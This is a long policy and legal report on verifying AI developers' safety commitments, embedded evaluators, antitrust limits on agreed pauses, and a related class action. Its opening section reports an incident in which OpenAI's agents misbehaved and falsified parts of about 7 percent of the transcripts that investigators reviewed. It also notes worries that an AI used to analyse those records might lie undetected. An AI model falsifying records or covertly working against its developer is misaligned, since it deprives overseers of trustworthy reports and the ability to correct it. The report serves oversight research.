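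*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the records the team reviewed came from the last week of that period. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the whole episode lasted two months.

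The team initially had two days on site. In its first reports, it raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted gaps in it. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and supplied fuller records. On the last visit, the researchers discovered that they had misunderstood a term used throughout the records. With only the original two days, they would have published with less data and with that mistake.

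The records consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The researchers could not read all this, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The Indian Express quotes Wijk complaining that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The researchers did not catch the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated.

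OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The researchers could say whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, beyond what the report disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot see what was removed, so they have to trust the researchers' judgement of it, which is better than having to rely on OpenAI's.

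METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models, an average of about $300 per transcript. The full cost was higher, because that figure excludes the researchers' salaries and the time of OpenAI's staff. The credits also went toward investigating only one incident, which the company had already disclosed. Searching a whole company for unreported violations could cost far more.

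### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

An assessor with good access may still be reluctant to report what it finds. Its independence depends on who appoints it, pays it and can end its work. Who sees the findings also affects how useful the assessor is to a rival developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end it | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer sees everything, others see what it publishes |
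| Paid outside audit | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | The developer, and others if the contract allows |
| Embedded evaluators | So far, the developer | Varies; METR took no payment for its August investigation | So far, the developer | The developer, and the public after redactions |
| Common auditor | Several developers or a government | A shared fund or a public budget | No single developer | Every participant, as far as the law and secrecy allow |

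The last row describes how a common auditor could work, since developers have not set one up on these terms.

Self-reporting requires few resources and keeps secrets inside the company, but it gives a rival only the evidence the developer chooses to share. Employees may risk their jobs by revealing more. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi does not say whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

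A paid audit brings in outside expertise and can cover routine testing. Anthropic, for example, is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its models. But an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest experimentally in another industry.

An assessor that refuses payment still faces some of this pressure, because it needs the company to give it access again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

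A common auditor would depend less on any one company and could judge all developers by the same standard. METR's Frontier Risk Report came closest to this, since METR examined internal models from four developers. But METR now works at Anthropic and OpenAI under separate agreements that give it different access, which makes the two companies harder to compare.

The main drawback of a common auditor is that it would know several rivals' secrets at once. CNA reports that companies already worry that evaluators could pass proprietary information to competitors. The auditor could reduce this danger by telling rivals only whether each developer had followed the norm. Its legal position would still depend on how the developers set it up and what information passed between them.

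### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. He called the first step key to making promises about the pace of development verifiable. The evaluators would assess a company's models and training, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

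Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

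Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. Their terms, as thezvi describes them, differ widely:

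| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a further assessment of monitoring is still open |
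| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These assessors can see some valuable evidence, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

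The assessors still have much less access than an employee. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

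The scope of the assessments is a bigger problem for a rival than these restrictions. As thezvi points out, none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. Even four excellent reports would leave a rival unsure whether OpenAI had kept a promise to slow down. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to Amodei's proposal, though Anthropic chose its evaluator and has kept its model architecture closed.

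The findings also take time to reach rivals. METR's August report appeared 44 days after the period it covered, and the public summary of the review of OpenAI's monitoring system appeared 72 days after that review ended. Such delays might be acceptable if a decisive lead takes a year to build, but they would use up much of the available time if rivals had only a few months to respond. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review of its monitoring system, but the public summary was broad, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

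The cost of permanent access is also unclear. Accounts of these arrangements give the number of people and months involved instead of the cost, and METR's $400,000 covers only part of one short investigation. Apollo's project will take 24 person-months of labour, and OpenAI must also provide computing power, security and staff time. These figures are too incomplete to show whether monitoring would cost developers less than they gain from restraint.

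By November, Amodei was proposing that legislation include embedded evaluators. A legal requirement could stop a company from ending an assessment because it disliked the findings, provided the law also barred the company from choosing its evaluator.

### Warnings that rivals cannot verify

Outside checks can also help developers believe each other's warnings. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in its models may want everyone to slow down, but its rivals may suspect it of exaggerating to gain time. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem in a model of two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

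Labs in this model can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, where hysteresis means a system's tendency to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint safety work.

A lab that discloses only the evidence that makes a warning look most severe can make its rival distrust all of it. If a lab runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving an alarming result by accident, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A rival who sees only that result and doesn't know about the other tests has little reason to worry.

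According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the developer receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Weak verification may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer believes there is a 10 percent chance of serious danger and will slow down only if that chance exceeds 50 percent. Its rival always warns when the danger is real, but also warns half the time when it is not. A warning therefore raises the first developer's estimate to only about 18 percent, which is too low to make that developer slow down.

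| Share of false warnings the developer can expose | Chance of danger after a warning that it cannot disprove |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Half | 31% |
| 90 percent | 69% |

The developer will act on a warning only if it can expose at least about 78 percent of false ones. Tests on publicly released models could meet that standard, because a rival can repeat them. Warnings about internal models are harder to check. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A rival could then read that OpenAI's models are dangerous without seeing the evidence, and would have to decide whether it trusted Apollo enough to slow down.

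## What antitrust law forbids competitors to agree

A developer that believes a rival's warning can legally slow down on its own judgement, but it takes on legal risk if it agrees with that rival to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts ask whether the companies made an agreement and, if they did, whether it restrains trade unreasonably. They do not apply the statute literally because, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw all of private contract law.

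### Who can sue

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists four kinds of antitrust enforcer: the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and private plaintiffs file most antitrust suits. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a private plaintiff can seek an injunction and treble damages, or three times its actual loss. If an unlawful pause cost business customers $100 million, they could claim $300 million.

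A sympathetic federal administration therefore offers limited protection. State attorneys general need not follow federal decisions about whom to sue, as Felstead points out, and customers can bring class actions. If the federal government does sue and wins at trial, private plaintiffs can use the judgment as prima facie evidence, which counts against the defendant unless the defendant rebuts it.

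### Acting alike without agreeing

Competitors often do the same thing because each watches the others. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it does not violate section 1. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) is an example. The owner of the Crest, a new cinema six miles from the centre of Baltimore, separately asked each big film distributor for the right to show new films first. They all refused, for much the same reasons, and kept first showings for eight downtown cinemas. The owner sued, but the jury found no conspiracy.

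The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It said that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel conduct but does not have to, and that parallel conduct alone is not an offence. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse the Crest, whatever the others did, because the Crest could draw on less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's audience. The distributors had conspired over first showings elsewhere in the country a few years before, but the jury did not have to conclude that they had also conspired in Baltimore.

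Later decisions gave parallel conduct more protection. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the U.S. Supreme Court described conscious parallelism as "not in itself unlawful", even where a few firms use it to keep prices above the competitive level. *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) concerned regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the customers' complaint before they could demand internal documents. According to vLex's *Disapproving 'Conley' Supreme Court Requires Conspiracy Complaint to Render Collective Action Plausible*, a complaint must now contain facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with) agreement". A plaintiff who knew only that several AI developers had slowed down around the same time would probably have the complaint dismissed.

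Under these rulings, competitors can still use some of the strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games. Suppose two developers each hold back as long as the other does, and each learns what the other is doing from its public releases. Game theorists would call this cooperation, but the developers may never have made an agreement in the legal sense, and a court could hardly order a company to ignore what its rivals do.

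### Invitations that rivals accept by acting on them

Companies can also make an agreement without meeting or signing anything. In July 1934 the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, which together supplied about three-quarters of the country's first-class feature films. Every copy of the letter named all eight recipients. The manager demanded that the distributors stop smaller cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for evening showings of major films and from showing those films in double bills. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed both restrictions in four cities, with one exception in Houston, and all of them refused a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

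Nobody testified to an agreement among the distributors, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) inferred one from the circumstances:

- Each distributor knew from the letter that its competitors were considering the same proposal.
- A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone would have risked losing the smaller cinemas' business. If all of them did so, they could expect higher profits.
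- The restrictions were a radical change from the industry's earlier practice, and the distributors accepted and rejected them in nearly the same places.
- The distributors called local managers as witnesses but none of the senior officials who had negotiated the terms.

The Court also held that the government did not need to prove an agreement among the distributors. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it. By the time they renewed the restrictions for two more years, each also knew that the others had joined.

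The distributors' motives explain much of the difference between the two cinema cases. In Baltimore each distributor had good reason to refuse the Crest whatever the others did, while in Texas the restrictions made sense for a distributor only if the others imposed them too. The payoff table for AI developers has the same structure as the Texas case, because a developer gets 0.6 if it restrains itself alone and 2.5 if its rival does the same. A plaintiff could therefore argue that no developer would have made a large sacrifice without some assurance that the others would too. A developer that delays a model because its own weights are poorly protected has a better answer, since that reason would hold even if no rival delayed.

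It is less clear whether a public offer counts as an invitation. Anthropic has offered to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same, so competitors know, as they did from the Texas letter of 1934, that the plan depends on joint action. But the offer sets no date and no limit on training, so a rival that later slowed down would not obviously be accepting it. A proposal with a start date, a limit on computing power and a list of the companies expected to join would be much closer to the Texas letter.

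A promise can also begin as one company's policy and later become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a promise only to stop competing could be a unilateral act. Assistance is different because the other project would presumably have to consent to it, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". He adds that the charter's trigger is so loosely defined that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

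### How enforcement produces evidence

The notice, monitoring and punishment that help a safety norm last can also help a plaintiff with the first question.

| Feature | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|
| Notice | To show that each developer knew of a common plan and expected the rest to follow it |
| Monitoring | To argue that companies seldom open their internal systems to a check unless they have promised something |
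| Punishment | To show that rivals treated a change of policy as a breach |

In the engineers' case, the National Society of Professional Engineers claimed that it had never enforced its ban on competitive bidding. The Supreme Court noted the trial court's finding that the Society and its members had policed the ban by contacting members and prospective clients. Talking about enforcement can be even more damaging, because the conversation can be direct evidence of a conspiracy. Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* gives the example of a wiretapped call in which two conspirators discussed the problems of enforcing their cartel. An email in which one developer complained to another that a third had trained too large a model would also be direct evidence.

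Companies routinely study their rivals' products, so safety tests on a competitor's public model are weak evidence of an agreement. Racing in response to a rival's racing is lawful because it is competition. The legal risk comes from telling rivals beforehand what they must do to avoid that response. A developer that keeps its reasons to itself is therefore safer in court, but its threat is less useful because rivals do not know what would provoke a race.

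Developers could instead sign an open contract with inspections and penalties. They would then have to concede the first question, as the engineers did when they admitted the essential facts, and win on the second.

### When a restraint is unreasonable

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without hearing any justification because they consider them so likely to harm competition. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output usually fall under this rule. Felstead also describes a "quick look", a shortened review for agreements that fall outside the per se rule but would seem harmful to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

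The rule of reason can excuse some promises not to compete, as an English case of 1711 illustrates. The seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area the bakery served. The public lost a possible competitor, but without such promises few people would buy a business, because the seller could reopen next door. The court upheld the promise because it supported a legitimate sale. Lawyers call such a restraint ancillary, whereas a "naked" restraint serves no purpose except to limit competition.

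An agreement among AI developers to stop training or releasing models looks like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association had restricted how many college football games its members could televise and had prevented them from selling the rights individually. The Court applied the rule of reason instead because competing teams cannot offer football at all unless they agree on some restraints, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The association still lost because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and the Court found no competitive benefit that justified this.

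Felstead cites the case for the idea that judges may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. Other decisions support that idea, but here the Court expressly said that inexperience was not its reason. Its reason was that football teams cannot sell a match without common rules. That reason is of limited use to AI developers, who already sell competing models without any agreement to restrain themselves. They might argue that businesses will not buy very powerful models unless the whole industry follows the same safety tests. That argument could support a testing standard, but it hardly supports an agreement to stop development.

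### The engineers' safety defence

Even if developers persuaded a court to use the rule of reason, they would still need to show a benefit that the court could consider. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred members from giving a client a price the client could compare with other engineers' prices before choosing an engineer. The Society defended the ban on public safety grounds, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense without deciding whether its factual claims were true.

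| Step in the argument | The Court's response |
|---|---|
| Competitive bidding lowers engineers' fees. | This may be so, but then the ban works by keeping fees up. |
| Lower fees tempt engineers to do inferior work. | There is some risk of this. Clients may choose to put quality first, and an engineer may refuse to quote a price until he understands the job. These are individual decisions, which antitrust law allows. |
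| Inferior work endangers the public. | The same is true of cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts. Exceptions for all dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. |
| The ban is therefore reasonable. | The rule of reason asks only how an agreement affects competition. Whether an industry would be better off with less competition is a question for Congress. |

The argument for a pause in AI development has the same steps. Competition pushes developers to release models quickly, haste leads them to test less, and poorly tested models endanger the public, so developers should agree to compete less. A court that followed the decision could accept all the facts in this argument and still reject it as a defence, because it assumes that competition itself is the problem.

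AI developers could argue that the Court's reason for trusting competition does not apply to some AI risks. The Court wrote that buyers' freedom to choose among rival offers improves every part of a bargain, including safety. This works when the buyer suffers from a bad product, as the owner of a badly designed factory does. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Customers may prefer a less careful developer, whose models arrive sooner and refuse fewer requests. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward pauses triggered by monitored tests because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.

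This answer is weak because the engineers' case also involved outsiders. A collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court spoke of harm to "the public at large". The real difference is the size of the harm and whether anyone could undo it. After a bridge collapses, lawsuits and new building codes can make the next one safer, and engineers can go on competing to build it. A large enough AI catastrophe would leave no such chance, and it could destroy the market that the Sherman Act protects. But the opinion contains no exception based on the amount of harm. A lower court would have to invent one, and the Supreme Court has already said that arguments of this kind should be made to Congress.

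The decision leaves two smaller openings. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld sales restrictions related to a product's safety if they did not harm competition and supported the seller's main aim of protecting the public. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would also have left open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's restrictions. He thought the engineers' ban far too broad because it applied even when a client had given every engineer full information about the job. A narrow rule, such as a requirement to run a specified test before release, fits both openings better than a general halt. However, Blackmun wrote for only two justices and only about professions that had long regulated themselves.

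### Three agreements among carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of having used their joint work on air pollution since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. The companies had presented this work, which included free sharing of patents, as a way to reduce smog sooner. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to fit cars sold outside California with a device that captures engine fumes, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some of them had been willing to.

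The carmakers settled that autumn through a consent decree, a court order that the parties negotiate without a trial, so no court tested the allegations. The decree barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls but contained no admission of guilt. If the allegations were true, both legal questions were easy to answer, because the companies had promised each other not to move first, and that promise removed the pressure a cleaner rival would have put on the rest.

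In the second American case, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached an understanding with California in July 2019 to cut their new cars' emissions faster than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry within weeks. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump criticised the carmakers on Twitter. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

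The inquiry therefore settled no legal question, but the concepts can still be applied to it. If each company had dealt only with California and would have accepted the terms whatever the others did, there may have been no agreement among competitors. If each had joined on the understanding that the rest would, California would have been in the position of the Texas cinema chain. On the second question, a plaintiff could have said that the terms deprived buyers of cheaper, less efficient cars. The carmakers could have replied that they remained free to compete on price and design and to make cars cleaner than the terms required. They never had to make these arguments in court, but they did have to respond to the federal investigation.

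In the third case, the European Commission found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission concluded that they had assured one another that none would compete by doing so. It fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

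The Commission had no objection to some of what the engineers discussed, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck, which made refilling easier without limiting how clean a car could be. In the 1969 and 2021 cases, the alleged or proven agreement set a ceiling on how much any company would do for public health. Antitrust law and public health both favour banning such an agreement, because it stops companies competing on cleanliness. The Californian terms set a floor, which can bring antitrust law and public health into conflict. AI developers could also set a ceiling, for instance by agreeing that none of them will publish more detailed test results than the others or install a costly safeguard first. Such an agreement could look like a responsible common standard from outside, so courts have good reason to be wary of safety as a defence.

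### How European law differs

Roughly the same two questions arise under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the basis of the 2021 decision, but the answers differ. On the first question, Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies can break the law by knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation, for example by exchanging confidential plans and then acting on them. As in the United States, they may still adapt independently to what rivals do.

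Article 101 separates agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that restrict it only in effect. The Commission put the AdBlue agreement in the first group. But European law has no complete equivalent of the per se rule, because companies can in principle defend any agreement under Article 101(3). They must prove that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

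Developers could therefore at least present evidence that a pause makes AI safer. They would struggle to meet the second condition if most of the people the pause protected were not their customers, and the fourth if every frontier developer stopped at once. If they failed, they would not face treble damages, but the Commission could fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

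## Forms of safety cooperation and their legal exposure

Developers can cooperate on safety in several ways that carry little antitrust risk, such as warning each other about attacks. The risk grows when they decide together how fast to build or release models. The table ranks six forms of cooperation from least to most exposed under American law.

| Form | What it adds to detection | What it adds to commitment | Main legal risk |
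|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | A published standard to compare with the company's conduct | Little, because the company can rewrite it | Very low without contact with rivals |
| Public promise conditional on rivals | Nothing by itself | A sign that the company might return a rival's restraint | A court could treat it as an invitation that rivals accepted |
| Technical threat sharing | Early warning of attacks and failures | Little | Commercial secrets may travel with the technical data |
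| Shared test standards | Results that rivals can compare | Public embarrassment for a company that falls short | The standard may exclude small rivals or limit what companies sell |
| Common auditor | Independent evidence about every participant | Depends on what follows a failed test | The auditor may become a channel for an agreement |
| Agreed pause | Duties to test and to notify rivals | Contractual penalties | A court could condemn it under the per se rule |

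The order is a judgement based mainly on Felstead, who thinks that a truly voluntary pause raises little concern, that courts would probably uphold most joint safety work under the rule of reason, and that a contract to pause carries considerable risk. The position of the conditional promise is the least certain. Companies that share threat information have an open agreement, but it does not limit what anyone sells. A conditional promise may not be part of any agreement, but if a court decided that it was, the agreement would concern output, where the law is strictest.

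### One company's policy

A company that sets its own safety policy makes no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. Section 2 does cover companies that act alone. It prohibits them from gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means, which could matter when a safety policy restricts who may use a model.

In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws, while others had to wait. This could exclude rivals, since a security firm with access might find flaws that a competitor without it would miss. But a company acting alone can usually choose its customers, and a plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That would be difficult while other developers sell models of similar strength. A challenge would be stronger if the selected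 organisations had a say in who else could join, because Anthropic would then be agreeing with some companies to keep out their competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. In a passage Felstead quotes, Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic had in mind several well-resourced labs in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions and each checking that the others had stopped.

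Anthropic's statement expresses an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but the statement does not set any of these rules. If every developer made the same statement, each could wait for the others to pause, and none would.

One company could break this deadlock by slowing down first. Suppose, with the payoffs from the running example, that a developer restrains itself for one period while its rival races. It gets 0.6 for that period instead of the 1.0 that each developer gets when both race, a loss of 0.4. If the rival then follows, both keep the norm from the next period on. If the rival does not, the developer goes back to racing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is at least 3 percent likely to follow. At 0.45, where the contest may end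 soon, the rival must be at least 33 percent likely to follow. A short, reversible slowdown may therefore be worth trying without any agreement.

Companies could avoid even that small loss by starting together, but someone would have to propose a date. If one company proposed it to named rivals, the proposal would look much more like the Texas cinema letter of 1934, from which the Supreme Court inferred an agreement.

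The heads of four companies came closer to a joint position on 12 September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on pacing that day and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with his proposals. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

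A plaintiff could read Altman's answer as an acceptance, but Altman could also have meant work that OpenAI can do alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought the necessary conversations had not yet happened, but a plaintiff could use it to show that he knew such conversations were legally risky. The reported replies contain no start date, training limit or penalty, so it would be hard to say what any of the companies had promised.

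### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after that exchange, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

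The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their public statements on 12 September. They also allege that the coordination began earlier. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs claim harm because a slowdown would reduce the value of a paid subscription.

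According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down for safety, or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the plaintiffs won on these terms, developers could still pause independently or because a law required it.

These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove them. The July statement may help them more than the September exchange. If each company believed it could not risk slowing down alone, a later slowdown by several of them would be hard to explain unless each had some assurance that the others would slow down too. But the employees who signed the statement were asking for government action, which the plaintiffs accept as legitimate, and those employees may not have been speaking for their employers.

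Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs must first plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse the same proposal on the same day give a court more evidence of a possible agreement than four companies that happen to slow down. The companies could answer that endorsing a rival's idea is not a promise to act on it, and that each had its own reasons to be careful.

The claimed harm may be harder to prove, because subscribers would need to show that an agreement made their model weaker or delayed it. They sued more than two months before Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining, and they would have to show that a deal with rivals caused that delay rather than Anthropic's own concerns. But the damages could be large if they succeeded. Suppose that a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 less a month, and that the class had 10 million members. Their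 loss over a year would be $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. These figures are invented, but a company's lawyers might take even a weak case seriously if the potential damages were this large.

The defences reported so far are procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, not a court, decides a dispute. On 27 October, the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse both (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, the judge denied the attempt to separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That was the latest ruling reported as of early December, and it did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or harmed anyone.

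### Warnings about threats and copied models

Developers can share safety incidents, near misses and methods for making models safer, so that they learn from each other's failures. Some already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that they have published very few details about how they share information.

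Exchanging safety reports helps companies defend themselves, but it is a poor way to catch violators because each company chooses what to report. The legal risk comes from sharing commercial details such as planned release dates and prices, which could help rivals compete less vigorously even without a formal agreement. Access to an unreleased model is also sensitive because a competitor may be able to work out when the model will go on sale and how good it will be. A report that describes a failure and its remedy but omits product plans would keep most of the safety value.

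OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reportedly shared information about attempts to copy their models. A copier can send a model many questions and train another model on the answers, which reproduces some of the original's abilities at much lower cost. Preventing this serves both the companies' safety and commercial interests, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards and is also a cheaper competitor.

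If the companies exchange only technical signs of copying, such as suspicious patterns of questions, each can decide for itself how to respond. Each has good reason to block a copier whatever the others do, just as each film distributor in Baltimore had its own reason to refuse the suburban cinema. An agreement among all three to cut off a list of customers would be much riskier legally. The excluded companies could call it a boycott by three powerful rivals, and they might be right if some of them had never copied anything.

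### Shared tests and common auditors

When every developer uses its own tests, a rival cannot tell whether a good result comes from a safe model or an easy test. Shared tests remove some of that doubt, but a developer can still train its models to pass a known test without making them safer. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) therefore suggests keeping some of the test material private. This makes cheating harder, but a small developer could then complain that its larger competitors had helped write private test material that it was not allowed to see.

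Much of the legal risk depends on what developers agree to do when a model fails a test. If they agree only to run the test and publish the result, each remains free to release its model, and customers are better informed. If they agree to withhold every model that fails, they limit what they sell, and they would have to defend that limit even if it were narrow and sensible.

A common auditor can run the tests, so that no developer selects the evidence its rivals see. The auditor's legal position depends on what it passes on. Publishing a pass or fail result gives competitors no private channel, but telling only the participating companies about one another's unreleased models could help them time their own releases.

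### The coordinated pausing scheme

Testing alone does not settle what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme for responding.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
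2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Other developers also improve their safeguards where appropriate.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

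Developers would also restrict access to similar models they already sell. Suppose one company's new model fails a test for biological weapons. Its competitors would have to stop training similar models even if their own had passed, and some of their customers might lose a product they already use. Those customers would have a much clearer complaint than subscribers who object to an exchange of public statements.

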